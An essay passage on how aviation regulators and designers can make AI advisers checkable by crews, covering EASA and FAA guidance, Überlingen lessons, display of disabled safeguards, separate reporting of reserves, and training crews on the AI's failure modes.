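EASA suggests that an AI tool used by an aviation organisation may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should meet standards that rise with the risk. Under this principle, a route planner whose plans are all separately reviewed needs less scrutiny than an adviser whose answers nobody can check, even if both use the same model.

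In June, EASA (2026) extended its draft guidance to Level 3 systems, including operations where the human is remote or absent. In the United States, the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. This distinction affects how far test results can be relied on, because a system that keeps learning may have changed since engineers tested it.

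Developers are already building AI advisers for the cockpit. Ryan describes FOR-DEC AI, which is meant to help crews compare options and identify uncertainty. It was one of ten finalists in a competition at EASA's September conference. Its maker says that the pilot still makes the decisions and that the software's reasoning can be traced. That would help a crew most if they could trace the reasoning back to readings they can see.

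### Designing a ship that its crew can check

Whether the pilot can check anything depends largely on decisions engineers made long before her flight. If the AI is the only thing aboard that reads the sensors, she can't compare its figure with anything. A separate display of the gauge, the engine log and the list of tanks would cost little compared with the rest of the ship, but it would have to be easy to read. Both aircraft at Überlingen had small TCAS displays that airlines had added later, and the BFU thought crews were more likely to overlook information on them.

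The display should also show when a safeguard is off. The controller in Zurich didn't know that his visual warning was missing, so seeing no warning may have reassured him. BFU recommended that such systems show at the controller's desk when they have failed. The ship's display should always distinguish "no leak detected" from "leak detector not working".

People should set the reserves, and the AI should report them separately from the ship's physical limits. Suppose the ship can change its velocity by 1,001 m/s, the return needs 1,000 m/s, and the rules require a reserve of 5 m/s. The AI should report all three figures instead of "impossible". They take a few seconds longer to read, but they show the pilot that the return is physically possible and that only the reserve, which people chose, rules it out. The manual should specify who may waive the reserve, and when.

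Designers could also require the AI to attach a certificate to its answer when one exists, or at least display what it compared when none does. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes a display that shows planners why the rover chose one path over the others. Eurasia Review suggests keeping a record that links each decision to the rule, sensor data and software version behind it. The record may come too late for the crew involved, but it would help engineers find the missing tank before another crew needs it.

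Crews also need training on how the AI can fail. ICAO's training objectives already require this for TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on aircraft. Pilots must show they know that TCAS can't detect aircraft without a working transponder, that it shuts down if it loses its altimeter data, and that its bearings are too inaccurate to use for choosing a left or right turn. A similar list for the ship's AI might include tanks missing from its data, objects not listed as things the crew can throw out, and reserves included in other figures without being labeled. Instructors could plant each of these mistakes in a drill.

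Crews who practise mostly on the AI's mistakes may come to expect them. Suppose that after many drills a crew doubts 90 percent of the AI's wrong verdicts and 10 percent of its right ones, and that in service only 2 percent of its verdicts are wrong. In 1,000 verdicts, the crew would doubt 18 wrong ones and 98 right ones, so about five out of six of their doubts would be mistaken. Most of those 98 mistakes will delay the crew by only a few minutes if they have learned to look at the tank when in doubt, but any of them could lead to the loss of the ship if they have learned to ignore the AI instead.
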